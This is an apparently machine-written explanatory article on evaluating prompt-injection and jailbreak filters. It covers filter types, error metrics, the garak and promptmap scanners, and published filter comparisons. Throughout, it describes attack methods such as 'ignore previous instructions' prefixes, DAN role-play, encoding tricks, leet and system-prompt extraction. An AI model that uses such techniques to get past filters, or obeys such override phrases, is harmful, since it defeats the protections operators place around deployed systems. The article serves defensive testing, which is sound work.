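# Testing prompt-injection and jailbreak filters with generated attack prompts

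## Injection and jailbreak filters and their two kinds of error

A prompt-injection or jailbreak filter screens text on its way into a large language model and either flags it as an attack or lets it pass. Companies put these filters in front of chatbots, email assistants and coding agents because anyone who can get text into a language model can try to change what the model does. Papers and product pages also call them detectors, guards or guardrails. To test a filter, testers run a corpus, or set, of attack prompts and harmless ("benign") prompts through it and count what it flags. Many of the attack prompts come from harnesses, which are programs that generate or load them in bulk. In *New prompt injection papers*, Simon Willison (2025), the developer who named prompt injection in 2022, agreed with security researchers at Meta that attempts to filter out injections have not proved reliable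 enough to depend on.

### Injection and jailbreak

A language model reads its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments coded as numbers. An application's developer writes a system prompt, a standing instruction such as "translate the following text into French". The application adds the user's text, and sometimes documents it has looked up, and the model continues the combined text. Nothing in the sequence reliably separates instructions from data. Prompt injection exploits this flaw by using text from a less trusted source to override instructions from a more trusted one. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

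In a direct injection, the user is the attacker. Willison's example is a translation app whose user tells it to forget about French and talk like an eighteenth-century pirate, which it does. In an indirect injection, the instruction comes from a third party, through a web page, an email or tool output that the model reads while working for somebody else. NIST points out that when such an instruction is planted deliberately, the victim is often the user. In one harmless accident, a chatbot that used software documentation to answer questions retrieved release notes that included, as a usage example, a request to play a witty gerbil. Asked about the meaning of life, the chatbot answered as a gerbil. Nobody had attacked anything, so whoever compiles a test corpus has to decide whether to class such a passage as an attack or as benign text.

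A jailbreak targets the restrictions a developer has placed on a model's outputs, many of them through training. For example, a user might jailbreak a model trained not to swear by asking it to play a foul-mouthed football coach in a comedy sketch. The attack doesn't have to involve a system prompt or a retrieved document.

Sources do not always follow these definitions. In a March 2024 post, Willison wrote that an attack is prompt injection only if the application concatenates untrusted text with trusted text. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025), an entry in a widely used list of security risks, calls jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. NIST classifies jailbreaks and direct injections as "direct prompting attacks" and acknowledges that one text can be both.

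The distinction between jailbreaks and injections matters for a filter, whatever the two are called. A jailbreak often shows in the text itself, through elaborate role-play, an odd encoding or a forbidden subject, while an injected instruction can look ordinary. The owner of an email assistant may ask it to find the latest sales figures and forward them to a colleague, but the same kind of request is an attack when it appears in an incoming email with a stranger's address. It is an attack because of where it came from and what the application can do, and a filter that receives only a string of text has neither piece of information. Willison therefore warned developers against buying a "prompt injection" filter trained on jailbreaks, because it may stop jailbreaks but let through the injected request for the sales figures.

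A single filter is still commonly used against both injections and jailbreaks. Both arrive as text by the same route, and people who plant instructions in documents borrow jailbreaking techniques. Many chat applications also keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt, so an injection that overrides the prompt removes those rules too. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a pair of freely available models, covers both kinds of attack with only two labels, "benign" and "malicious". The first version, *Prompt Guard 86M*, had a separate label for injections, but the sample texts on its page suggest that the two kinds were hard to tell apart. The injection example is a polite request to recommend one product above all others, while the jailbreak example is a demand to disregard earlier instructions and reveal the system prompt, which looks much more like an injection on Willison's definition.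 A single "malicious" label avoids this dispute, but a tester who wants to know which of the two problems a filter handles has to sort the attacks in the corpus and count each kind separately.

### Kinds of filter

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes a basic arrangement in which the filter receives one input string and returns a yes or no, or a score that a cut-off turns into a yes or no. Flagged inputs are blocked, and the rest go to the model unchanged. The filter keeps no record of earlier requests and does not receive the model's output. Some products also screen that output, which is a different task. Almost any binary text classifier can serve as the filter.

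The simplest filters are keyword rules, which look for phrases and patterns that tend to occur in attacks. They need very little compute, and it is easy to see why a rule fired. But they also flag harmless text, such as a security lecturer quoting an attack phrase, and they miss attacks that use different wording. A related check measures perplexity, roughly how improbable a text is according to a language model, because attack strings assembled by a search algorithm often read as gibberish.

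To build a fine-tuned text classifier, a developer takes a small pretrained language model and trains it further on prompts labelled "attack" or "benign". The model usually comes from the BERT family, which is better suited to labelling text than to writing it. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 is a classifier of this type. Such a classifier can flag wordings that aren't on any list, but what it learns depends on the examples, and Meta recommends further fine-tuning on data from the application.

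A developer without labelled examples can ask a general-purpose language model to judge whether a text contains an attack. The instructions to the judge can describe the application, which helps with requests that are harmless in one setting and hostile in another. However, each check requires another model call, and the verdict can change with the wording of the instructions. Like the model it protects, the judge also receives its instructions and the attacker's text through a single channel. NIST warns that filters built on language models are themselves open to attack and may fail on the same inputs as the models they protect, in which case the filter adds less protection than it seems to.

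The last kind reads a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer as it processes a text. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, takes the list $h$ from one layer at the last token of the user's message and fits a logistic regression to it. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the products and squeezes the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

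$$s = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $w$ holds the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. Researchers call this a linear probe. It classifies the text after the model has read it and before the model writes anything. It needs access to the model's internals, which a customer renting a closed model over the internet does not have. But it can use the whole context the model has read, including the descriptions of the tools that an agent may call. Fomin notes that filters with a text-only interface, such as Prompt Guard 2, have no input for these descriptions.

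### Counting the two errors

Each of these filters can miss an attack or block a benign prompt. The second error is easy to underrate. When a chatbot declines a harmless question, the user can sometimes rephrase or explain, but a prompt that the filter blocks never reaches the model, as Shire and Kim observe.

A filter might flag 180 of the 200 attacks in a corpus and 40 of its 800 benign prompts.

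| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Benign prompts | 40 | 760 | 800 |

The catch rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the filter flags, here 180/200 = 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign prompts that the filter flags, here 40/800 = 5%. Each rate uses only one row of the table, so neither would change if the corpus had ten times as many benign prompts of the same kind.

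Precision is the share of flagged texts that are attacks, so it is calculated down a column of the table rather than across a row. Of the 220 flagged texts, 180 were attacks, so precision is 180/220 = 81.8%, and a person reviewing the flagged texts would find nearly one in five of them harmless. Precision depends on the share of attacks in the corpus and drops steeply where attacks are rare.

Many papers fold precision and catch rate into one figure, F1, their harmonic mean. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for the catch rate,

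$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2 \times 0.818 \times 0.90}{0.818 + 0.90} \approx 0.86$$

The same F1 comes directly from the table as 2 × 180 / (2 × 180 + 40 + 20). F1 gives equal weight to a blocked benign prompt and a missed attack, and it does not count the 760 benign prompts that passed correctly. Plain accuracy, the share of all 1,000 texts that the filter sorted correctly, is 94%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a filter that flagged nothing would score 80% on this corpus.

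### Moving the threshold

Most filters produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the filter flags a text. Sometimes the threshold is already set in the software. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard 2* uses the probability of "malicious" as the risk score and the more likely of the two labels as the verdict, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5.

Suppose the counts above came from a threshold of 0.5, and the tester raises it to 0.8. The filter now blocks fewer texts of both kinds, say 150 attacks and 8 benign prompts. Blocked benign prompts fall from 40 to 8, but missed attacks rise from 20 to 50, giving a catch rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Each such pair of rates is an operating point of the filter. Moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both at once requires a better filter.

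F1 falls only slightly, from 0.86 to 0.84, although precision has risen to 150/158 = 94.9% and the catch rate has fallen. This is because F1 does not distinguish between the two kinds of error, and the total number of errors is almost the same, 58 instead of 60. The two settings are very different for the people who run the application. An assistant that can send money might justify the lower threshold, while a public help desk where the worst outcome is a silly answer might not.

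A tester can also make a filter look better than it is by choosing its threshold after seeing the test results. Shire and Kim prevent this by fixing every threshold before the stress tests begin. For filters they train themselves, they use the threshold with the highest F1 on a separate validation set. They run ready-made filters at their default thresholds.

Researchers can compare filters without choosing a threshold by drawing a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the catch rate against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The curve runs from the corner where the filter flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. The example filter's curve passes through the points (1%, 75%) and (5%, 90%). The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign prompt, with ties counting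 half. The corpus here has 200 × 800 = 160,000 such pairs, so an AUC of 0.98 would mean that the filter puts about 156,800 of them in the right order. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

AUC measures how well a filter's scores rank texts, but not how the filter performs at the setting an operator will use. The two known points in the example are compatible with any AUC between roughly 0.89 and 0.99. Most of this possible variation comes from false-positive rates above 5%, where few operators would want to run a filter.

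### The filter alone, or the filter and the model

All of these measures evaluate the filter on its own. An attack that the filter passes counts as a miss, whatever happens next. Shire and Kim chose this definition because what happens next depends on the model, its training and the application around it. The alternative is to test the whole pipeline and record the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks after which the model did what the attacker wanted.

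Two models behind the same filter can have different attack success rates, even though the filter's catch rate is the same. Suppose that with the filter off, a model obeys 30 of the 200 attacks, an attack success rate of 15%. With the filter back at its first setting, 20 attacks reach the model and it obeys 4 of them, so the rate falls to 2%. If a different model behind the same filter obeys 12 of those 20, its rate is 6%, although the filter catches 90% of the attacks in both cases. The catch rate is useful to a developer choosing among filters for several products, but a developer deciding whether a particular assistant is safe to connect to customers' mailboxes needs that assistant's attack success rate. The second developer should also ask for the false-positive rate, because the attack success rate doesn't count the 40 people whose harmless prompts the filter blocked.

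## Scanners that generate attack prompts (from 2023)

Most programs that produce attack prompts in bulk measure how often attacks succeed against a model, not how often a filter catches them. Security testers call these programs vulnerability scanners, after the tools that search a computer network for weak points. People who test filters use them because each comes with a large stock of attacks. The best known is garak, short for Generative AI Red-teaming and Assessment Kit. According to the Wikipedia article *Garak (software)*, the computer scientist Leon Derczynski first released it in June 2023, and the chipmaker NVIDIA now maintains it. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, October 2024) compares four open-source scanners.

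### How a garak scan runs

*garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024) has a few interchangeable parts. One of these, the generator, sends prompts to the target and returns the target's text. It also handles logins and retries. The target can be a model on the tester's own computer, a rented model, or any web service that accepts and returns text. It need not contain a language model, so a tester can point garak at a filter.

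Probes supply the prompts, and each tests for one kind of failure. Many send injections or jailbreaks. Others ask for malware, try to get the model to recommend software packages that don't exist, or ask questions that models tend to get wrong. According to garak's *Key Concepts and Classes*, a probe stores each prompt in a record called an attempt, and the generator adds the target's responses to it.

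A tester can insert a "buff" between the probe and the generator to alter the prompts. Buffs can paraphrase a prompt, translate it, put it in lower case or re-encode it, for example in Base64, a scheme that writes any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. No buff runs unless the tester selects one, and garak then sends only the altered prompts by default. To find out whether paraphrasing made a difference, the tester has to change a setting so that garak sends the originals too.

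Scorers, which garak calls detectors, then examine the responses. Some search for a string that indicates a successful attack, such as a statement that the model has been jailbroken. Derczynski and colleagues compare these to antivirus signatures, which recognise only cases already listed. Other scorers are trained classifiers, for instance for toxic language. A scorer returns a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means the attack worked, and garak's default threshold for a hit is 0.5.

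garak's harness (a narrower use of the word than usual) decides which scorers to use with each probe. By default, it uses the ones that the probe's developer recommended. garak's *Managing it* also describes a setting that uses every chosen scorer with every chosen probe. During a scan, garak writes a report file with the prompts, responses and scores, and a separate "hit log" with only the successful attacks. Derczynski and colleagues print extracts from a scan of OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 that produced 11,426 hit log entries.

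### Static, dynamic and adaptive probes

The developers of garak describe release 0.15.0 as a combination of static, dynamic and adaptive probes. A static probe sends a fixed list of prompts. One sends 666 jailbreak prompts that researchers collected from online communities. Others send versions of "DAN" ("do anything now"), a widely circulated role-play in which the model is supposed to have no restrictions. Every target gets the same prompts, which makes results easy to repeat, but anyone who downloads garak can read all of them in advance.

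A dynamic probe assembles its prompts from parts when the scan starts. For example, it might insert one of several payloads (the text that the attacker wants the model to produce or act on) into a template and encode the payload. Each additional list of parts multiplies the number of prompts, but the prompts still use only a few underlying ideas.

An adaptive probe generates its next prompt from the target's last response. garak's example, atkgen, uses a small language model as the attacker. To train it, Derczynski and colleagues took a public collection of conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave. They ran a toxicity classifier over the chatbot's replies and kept the conversations that ended in a toxic one. They then paired chatbot messages from these conversations with the human messages that followed, and fine-tuned GPT-2, a model from 2019, to generate the human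 message when given the chatbot's. In a scan, the attacker writes each message using only the target's latest reply, for up to five exchanges.

Even this simple attacker drew toxic replies from all seven models that Derczynski and colleagues tried, at rates from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, a freely available model from Meta. The experiment is old, and the models are older, but it is relevant to filters because the attacker adapts to the model's conversation. If a filter blocks a message, the attacker receives the block notice as though it were the next line of dialogue, and its training did not prepare it to make use of that. This kind of adaptive probe is therefore still very different from an attacker who studies the filter.

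Some of garak's methods search automatically for text that breaks a particular model. Because this search is slow, garak also offers "cached" versions, which reuse a fixed set of strings from an earlier search. Those strings were optimised against a different system, so catching most of them is weak evidence that a filter would catch strings optimised against the filter itself.

### From template to reported rate

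garak's encoding probes show how a handful of templates becomes a long list of prompts. Each of these probes covers one encoding, and the 2024 version had more than a dozen, among them Base64, Morse code and ROT13, which moves every letter thirteen places along the alphabet. The probe starts with short payloads. garak's default groups include ethnic slurs and fragments of web code for a cross-site scripting attack, as well as a general set. It encodes each payload and places it in templates that ask the target to decode the text, with a slot for the name of the encoding, as garak's reference page describes.

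Combining 30 payloads with 4 templates gives 120 prompts for one encoding and 1,440 for twelve, although a person had to write only the four templates. garak has a soft limit of 256 prompts per probe, so with 100 payloads and the same four templates it would send about 256 of the 400 possible combinations.

It then sends each prompt several times, because a language model can respond differently to the same text. The core configuration sets the number to five, as does the sample configuration in NVIDIA's *Create an Auditor Configuration*. The introduction to release 0.15.0 still gives ten, so a tester should record the number used in the run. At five per prompt, the 120 prompts produce 600 responses.

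The main scorer for this family checks whether the decoded payload appears in the response. In one entry in the hit log for GPT-3.5, the ROT13 payload decodes to "You other brothers can't deny", a line from a rap song. The model decoded it, which met the probe's stated goal of making the model output an encoded payload, and the scorer gave the response a 1. The lyric is harmless, but the hit shows that the model will decode ROT13 on request, and someone could try the same method with a harmful payload.

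garak reports hits as a share of responses, so if 90 of the 600 responses contained the payload, the attack success rate would be 15%. That percentage could come from 18 prompts that worked all five times or from 90 prompts that worked once each. The example in garak's *reading the results* has the same rate on a smaller scale, with 17 of 20 responses in order and 3 not. Recent versions add a 95% confidence interval, which garak prints beside the rate, for example 45.23% with a range from 40.50% to 50.30%. To get the range, garak resamples the results 10,000 times and corrects for the scorer's known errors. It does this only with 30 or more results and only where someone has measured how well the scorer performs. Even then, 600 responses carry less information than 600 unrelated attacks would, since prompts from one template tend to succeed or fail together.

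### promptmap and other harnesses

Utku Sen, a security researcher, rewrote his scanner promptmap in 2025 after someone stole the system prompts of an AI writing service he had built. He recounts in *Testing Prompt Injection Attacks with promptmap2* that the attacker sent him the prompts in a private message about an hour after he announced the service. When Sen tried the same attack, it failed. The attacker told him it had worked in only one of eleven attempts.

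The new promptmap therefore sends each attack five times by default. This would often have missed the attack that caught Sen. If an attack works one time in eleven and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing it work at least once in five attempts is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^5 \approx 38\%.$$

It would take 32 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

The attacks are written as rules, short text files that a user can edit. Each rule has a name, a category, a severity and a prompt. The current version has more than 50 rules in six categories, including attempts to steal the system prompt and to distract an application from its purpose, according to SourceForge (2026). These are static attacks, in the terms used for garak.

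Promptmap's method for judging whether an attack worked has changed. Its March 2025 documentation, preserved by Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, includes a sample result in which a food-delivery assistant revealed its instructions. The scorer's stated reason was that the response contained the words "helpful", "assistant" and "delivery" from the system prompt. The leak was real, but an innocent reply from a food-delivery assistant could easily contain all three words. In the current version, a second language model, the controller, judges the response, and each rule can state the conditions for a pass or a fail. The controller can recognise a leak in different words, but it can also misjudge one, so a tester should read a sample of its verdicts.

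promptmap can run in two ways. In white-box mode the tester supplies the system prompt and chooses the model, and promptmap puts the two together and attacks the result. In black-box mode it sends the attacks to the web address of a finished application. The tester doesn't need to know what is behind that address, and any filter in front of the application will take part in the test.

According to Starlog's *Promptmap*, a third-party description, the tool marks a rule as failed as soon as one repetition of an attack succeeds. An attack that works once in five tries would then count as one failed rule out of one, whereas garak would count one hit in five responses, or 20%. Promptfoo, another open-source testing tool and now part of OpenAI, has published a warning about such comparisons, *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*. It gives the example of an attack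 that works 1% of the time, whose success rate would be about 1% with one attempt per target but 98% with 392 independent attempts if any success counts.

Two harnesses can also share material, in which case a filter that does well in both has passed two versions of the same test. PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for the same kind of testing, has a set of *Garak Scenarios* that reproduce garak's encoding probe. The probe encodes harmful text, asks the target to decode it and scores the response. By default, PyRIT takes up to three items of text from garak's own collections of slurs and web-code fragments.

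### Connecting a scanner to a filter

When a tester scans an application behind a filter, garak's default score combines the effects of the filter and the model. A harmless response may mean that the filter blocked the prompt or that the model refused. Derczynski and colleagues ran into this problem with Cohere's models. They could not complete their atkgen experiment because Cohere's interface rejected the attacker's messages as too toxic.

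A scanner can count a blocked prompt as a successful attack. garak includes a dummy target that always returns an empty response, and its developers warn that this target will fail some probes, such as those that expect the model to contradict a false claim. A filter that blocks prompts by returning nothing would fail them too. Testers should check how the scorer treats a filter's block message before trusting any scan run through that filter.

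The most direct test sends the prompts to the filter alone and counts how many it flags. In March 2025, promptmap had a mode for this. The user supplied a "firewall" model, meaning a language model instructed to answer "true" to malicious prompts and "false" to others, and set "true" as the condition for passing. promptmap then sent its attack rules, and a pass meant the model had flagged the attack. Because the mode sent only attacks, a model that answered "true" to everything would have passed every test. SourceForge's list of features for the later version doesn't include this mode, so it may have been removed.

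garak can do the same job with some preparation. garak's web connector can send the prompts to a filter's address, but the usual scorers are useless there. An encoding scorer looks for the decoded payload, and since a filter only returns a label or a number, the scorer would never find it. garak would report an attack success rate of zero for a filter that let everything through. The tester has to write a small scorer that reads the filter's verdict and treats "benign" as a hit. The attack success rate in the report is then the filter's miss rate, and garak's pass rate, which garak defines as one minus the attack success rate, is the catch rate.

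The tester can also run the probes against the dummy target, take the prompts from the report file and feed them to the filter with a separate script. This requires no model calls. It suits static and dynamic probes but not adaptive ones, which need real replies. The hit log of an earlier scan would be a poor substitute for the report file. DefectDojo's *Garak (LLM vulnerability scanner)* explains that every line in a hit log is a hit, so the log contains only prompts that beat one particular model.

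If the filter is an ordinary classifier, five copies of each prompt add no information, because it gives the same text the same score every time. The copies would only make the sample look five times larger and the confidence interval too narrow. One copy is enough unless the filter uses a language model's verdict, which may change from one call to the next.

The tester must also leave out probes that contain no attack. One garak probe, for example, tests whether the model will wrongly deny that 7253 is a prime number. A filter that lets this question through is working properly, but a tester who ran all of garak's probes and counted every unflagged prompt as a miss would lower its score. The encoded song lyric is harder to classify, because the request to decode it has the form of an attack but the content is harmless. Testers can reasonably include it or leave it out, provided they decide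 before they see the filter's results.

Meta's Prompt Guard reads at most 512 tokens at once, and Meta recommends splitting longer texts and scanning the pieces. Role-play jailbreaks can be long, so a test script that cuts each prompt off after 512 tokens may get quite different results from a product that scans all the pieces.

A tester can instead leave the scanner as it is, scan the application with and without the filter, and compare attack success rates. *LLM Vulnerability Scanning*, part of the documentation for NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding controls to chatbots, reports garak results for one sample chatbot in four configurations. The first is the bare model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. The second adds general instructions in the system prompt, the third adds "dialogue rails" that keep conversations on permitted topics, and the fourth adds moderation, in which a language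 model checks both the input and the output. The figures are the percentages of attack attempts that failed, for six of the twelve groups of probes.

| Probe group | Bare model | With instructions | With dialogue rails | With moderation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing an offensive word | 92.8 | 69.5 | 99.3 | 100 |
| DAN role-play | 27.3 | 40.7 | 61.3 | 52.7 |
| Encoding | 90.3 | 98.2 | 100 | 100 |
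| Goodside (attacks from one researcher) | 32.2 | 32.2 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Repeating training text | 76.8 | 85.7 | 89.6 | 100 |
| Malware requests | 50.2 | 92.2 | 93.7 | 100 |

The last two columns come closest to a test of a filter because they differ only in moderation, though moderation combines the input check and the output check. On malware requests, moderation removed the remaining 6.3% of successful attacks. No encoding attacks succeeded even without moderation, so the results would look the same whether moderation caught all of the encoded prompts or none. Comparing scans with and without a filter can only show the filter's effect on attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

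The share of DAN attempts blocked fell from 61.3% to 52.7% when moderation was added, although a check that can only block should not help attackers. The NeMo Guardrails documentation doesn't explain the drop or give the number of attempts, so it could be chance. The scorer may also have misclassified the text the chatbot returns when a check blocks something. Either way, the documentation's conclusion that the full set of controls is nearly perfect does not fit a configuration in which almost half of the DAN attempts succeeded. The documentation does acknowledge that strong protection may block valid requests and that basic scans do not test for this.

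A test is most informative when it records both the filter's decision and the model's response for each prompt. This requires the filter to score prompts without blocking any, so that every prompt reaches the model. Some products, such as Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection*, make this easy. It writes a score from 1 to 99 into a field that the customer's own rules can act on, so a tester could log the field and leave the rules off. A low score on Cloudflare's scale means a likely attack, the reverse of garak's scale, and a script that overlooks this will reverse the results.

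In the earlier example, a filter flagged 180 of 200 attacks, and the model obeyed 30 of the 200 with the filter off. The log would look like this:

| | Model obeyed | Model did not obey | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flagged | 26 | 154 | 180 |
| Filter passed | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

Of the 30 attacks that worked on this model, the filter caught 26, or 87%, slightly below its catch rate of 90% on all 200. The other two methods give only some of these numbers. Testing the filter alone gives only the right-hand column, and running two separate scans gives the 30 and the 4 but not how many of the other 170 attacks the filter would have flagged. The log also lets the tester read the four prompts that got past both the filter and the model, and the next repair should usually start with those.

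This method requires access to the filter's decisions, and the tester must match each response to its prompt. If garak collects five responses to each prompt, the filter's single decision applies to all five. The tester must then choose whether to count a prompt as obeyed if the model obeyed it at least once or to average over the five responses, and report which.

### What a garak scan can show

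With garak, Derczynski and colleagues aim only to help people explore a model and discover its weaknesses, in the way a security team probes a network. A scan can show which attack strategies are more likely to make a particular model fail, and in what ways. Someone deciding how to deploy the model can then look more closely at those weaknesses.

They reject using the totals as a ranking. "It would be pointless to attempt to treat garak results as a benchmark", they write, because testers configure each run differently and the same output may be a failure in one application and acceptable in another. They argue that a model has no failures for a scan to find until someone has decided what it may and may not do. They also say that no scan can be complete, because no one can list every weakness of even a single model. Scorers misjudge some responses, so a precise measurement might require people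 to label responses separately for each model.

garak has since acquired features that sit awkwardly with this position. Its reports now compare each result with those of a set of recent models, as a Z-score, which is the distance from their average in standard deviations. They also assign grades from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). These help a newcomer to tell whether a 15% failure rate is ordinary or alarming, but they are a form of benchmarking. The original objection applies with less force when a tester runs two filters on the same prompts, with the same version of garak and the same scorer. The result is a fair comparison on those prompts. How far it extends to other attacks depends on how well the prompts represent them, which garak doesn't measure.

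Derczynski and colleagues expect that representativeness to decline over time. In an appendix about test sets for toxic language, they describe how developers learn to handle the examples in a fixed set, or unknowingly train on them after someone publishes the set on the web. Scores then rise while the set covers less of what happens outside it. The same can happen when a developer trains a filter on a scanner's public prompts. This is partly why they built atkgen and let garak use its record of successful attacks to train new attackers.

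## Measuring the catch rate on generated prompts (from 2024)

A catch rate is a fraction, and a tester has to make several choices before calculating either number in it. Most of these choices come up in *Performance Comparison of Early Prompt Injection Detection Solutions* (Gakh, 2024), a master's thesis at Tallinn University of Technology that tested three open-source filters (LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff) on 5,081 attacks generated for the purpose.

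### The Tallinn comparison

All the attacks aimed to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt. Gakh built a small application in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answered questions about stored documents. Gakh varied plain requests for the chatbot's instructions with synonyms, which produced 320 prompts that worked, and then added techniques to them. An "ignore" prefix tells the model to disregard what came before. Repeated characters put a long run of symbols between the system prompt and the request. Prefix injection asks the model to begin its answer with words of agreement, and leet replaces some letters with similar-looking digits or symbols. After each addition, Gakh ran the new prompts on the application and kept only those that still drew out the system prompt, up to 1,000 per class. The rest of the corpus was 50 handwritten benign prompts.

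LLM Guard's filter was a single fine-tuned classifier. Vigil and Rebuff each combined four checks. Both applied keyword rules and compared a text with stored attacks by converting each into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. Both also put a canary word, a random string, in the system prompt, because its appearance in a response suggests a leak. For the fourth check, Vigil used a classifier and Rebuff used a language model as a judge.

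The table gives catch rates in percent. Gakh reports the rates for each class, and the last two rows follow from them by arithmetic.

| Class of attack | Prompts | LLM Guard | Vigil | Rebuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 320 | 45.3 | 86.3 | 99.1 |
| Prefix injection | 170 | 73.5 | 84.1 | 87.6 |
| Leet | 60 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 88.3 |
| Repeated characters | 531 | 0.6 | 49.9 | 98.3 |
| Ignore | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
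| Ignore, repeated characters | 1,000 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Ignore, leet | 1,000 | 72.1 | 80.8 | 97.4 |
| Ignore, leet, repeated characters | 1,000 | 51.9 | 64.2 | 99.6 |
| All prompts together | 5,081 | 69.8 | 82.0 | 98.6 |
| Average of the eight classes | | 62.9 | 76.9 | 96.3 |

LLM Guard caught every plain "ignore" attack but only 3 of the 531 that relied on repeated characters alone. Vigil's result for leet attacks comes from how it combined its checks. Its classifier, a newer version of LLM Guard's, caught 59 of the 60 leet attacks by itself. But Vigil acted on the classifier's result only when the comparison with stored attacks also flagged the prompt, and that comparison matched fewer than half of them. Rebuff, by contrast, flagged a prompt if any of its checks fired.

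Rebuff had the highest F1 score, 0.991, even though it flagged 22 of the 50 benign prompts. The corpus had a hundred times as many attacks as benign prompts, so those 22 errors hardly affected the score. A filter that flagged every prompt would have scored 0.995.

*Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (Gakh and Bahsi, 2025), a later paper from the same work, avoids some of these problems. It used eleven classes of 1,000 attacks each and 1,000 benign prompts. Gakh and Bahsi point out that a filter could still reach an F1 of about 0.956 on this corpus by flagging everything, and they add a version of F1 that gives much more weight to precision. LLM Guard caught 99.9% of the attacks and flagged 12.7% of the benign prompts. Rebuff caught 98.1% and flagged 3.4%, while Vigil caught 83.8% and flagged none. The Rebuff tested here was an improved version with a stronger judge and a repaired canary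 check, and some of the thresholds came from the test prompts.

LLM Guard's catch rate rose from 69.8% to 99.9% because it had switched to the newer classifier, which had already caught 5,073 of the 5,081 attacks in the thesis when Gakh ran it inside Vigil. Gakh suspected that the classifier's training data now included these popular techniques.

### What counts as a catch

Repeated attempts matter only for a filter whose verdict on the same prompt can change between calls, such as Rebuff with its language-model judge. If such a filter flags a prompt in four calls out of five, its catch rate on that prompt is 80% per attempt. If the verdicts are independent, an attacker who sends the prompt five times will get it past the filter at least once with probability $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. A report should therefore give the number of attempts and state whether a prompt that passes once counts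 as missed.

The tester also has to decide which outcomes count as catches. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) tested prompt-shield, the author's own open-source filter, and counted a text as detected if the filter blocked it, flagged it or gave it a risk score of at least 0.5. The filter's threshold was 0.7, so a text with a score of 0.6 counted as a catch even if the filter would not have acted on it.

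Measuring a catch rate also requires a rule for counting filter errors. Rebuff's judge sometimes responded to a prefix-injection attack with ordinary text instead of a score, which caused an error. In the thesis, such an error counted as a score of zero, and the judge caught 6 out of 170 attacks in that class. In the results of the 2025 paper, the same kind of error counts as a detected attack, although the paper's description of the method still gives the old rule. The right rule depends on whether the application blocks a prompt or passes it on when its filter fails.

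Some catches are due entirely to a rule that blocks prompts by default. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) examined BARBICAN, their own research group's gateway for screening text between a language model and its tools. It caught 10,084 of 12,500 attacks (80.7%). When its early stages cannot classify a prompt confidently, they send it to a classifier, and the gateway blocks the prompt unless a further rule releases it. The classifier labelled 1,342 of these prompts benign, but about 99% of them were attacks. The gateway blocked all but 12 of the 1,342, so roughly 1,300 of its catches were attacks that the classifier had labelled benign.

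This makes it hard to say what the classifier contributes. When Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş switched it off and allowed the prompts referred to it, the gateway caught 673 fewer attacks. When they instead kept the referrals and replaced every verdict with "malicious", the gateway caught 12 more attacks than it had with the classifier's own verdicts and flagged no additional benign prompts. The 673 catches had depended on the referral and on blocking by default, and hardly at all on the classifier's judgement.

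### Pooled rates and averages over families

LLM Guard's pooled catch rate in the thesis, 69.8%, gives every prompt equal weight. The four classes with an "ignore" prefix contain 79% of the prompts. LLM Guard caught 81% of the prompts in those classes and 29% of those in the other four. The class sizes depend on the number of synonyms in the templates, the share of prompts that worked on GPT-3.5 and the cap of 1,000, so they don't measure how often attackers use each technique.

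Averaging the eight class rates stops the largest classes from dominating and gives 62.9%. But this average depends on how the tester defines the classes. If the four "ignore" classes count as one family, the same LLM Guard verdicts give an average of 52.1% over five families. A tester can avoid choosing the most flattering figure by fixing the families before the test and publishing the rate for each one.

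Small classes, however, make the class average noisy. One extra catch among the 60 leet attacks raises that class's catch rate by 1.7 percentage points, as much as 17 extra catches would in a class of 1,000. The classes in the 2025 corpus are equal in size, so the pooled rate and the class average are identical.

Pooling can also make a filter look worse. Munirathinam ran prompt-shield's keyword rules on three public sets of attacks. The rules caught 64.0% of 200 prompts built from templates by Liu and colleagues, 55.2% of 5,968 prompts from garak and 85.2% of 2,108 from the InjecAgent benchmark. The pooled rate is 63.0%, lower than the 68.1% average of the three rates, because garak supplies 72% of the prompts. Some of garak's prompts are designed to draw toxic text out of a model through an innocent-looking task. The rules caught none of these, and Munirathinam considers them outside the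 filter's scope, but they still count as misses in the 55.2%.

The differences between types of attack are much larger than those between the three sets. Averaged across the sets, the rules caught about 92% of attacks that openly override instructions and about 37% of indirect injections that read like ordinary requests. An operator who expects mostly one type can weight the family rates accordingly:

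$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i$$

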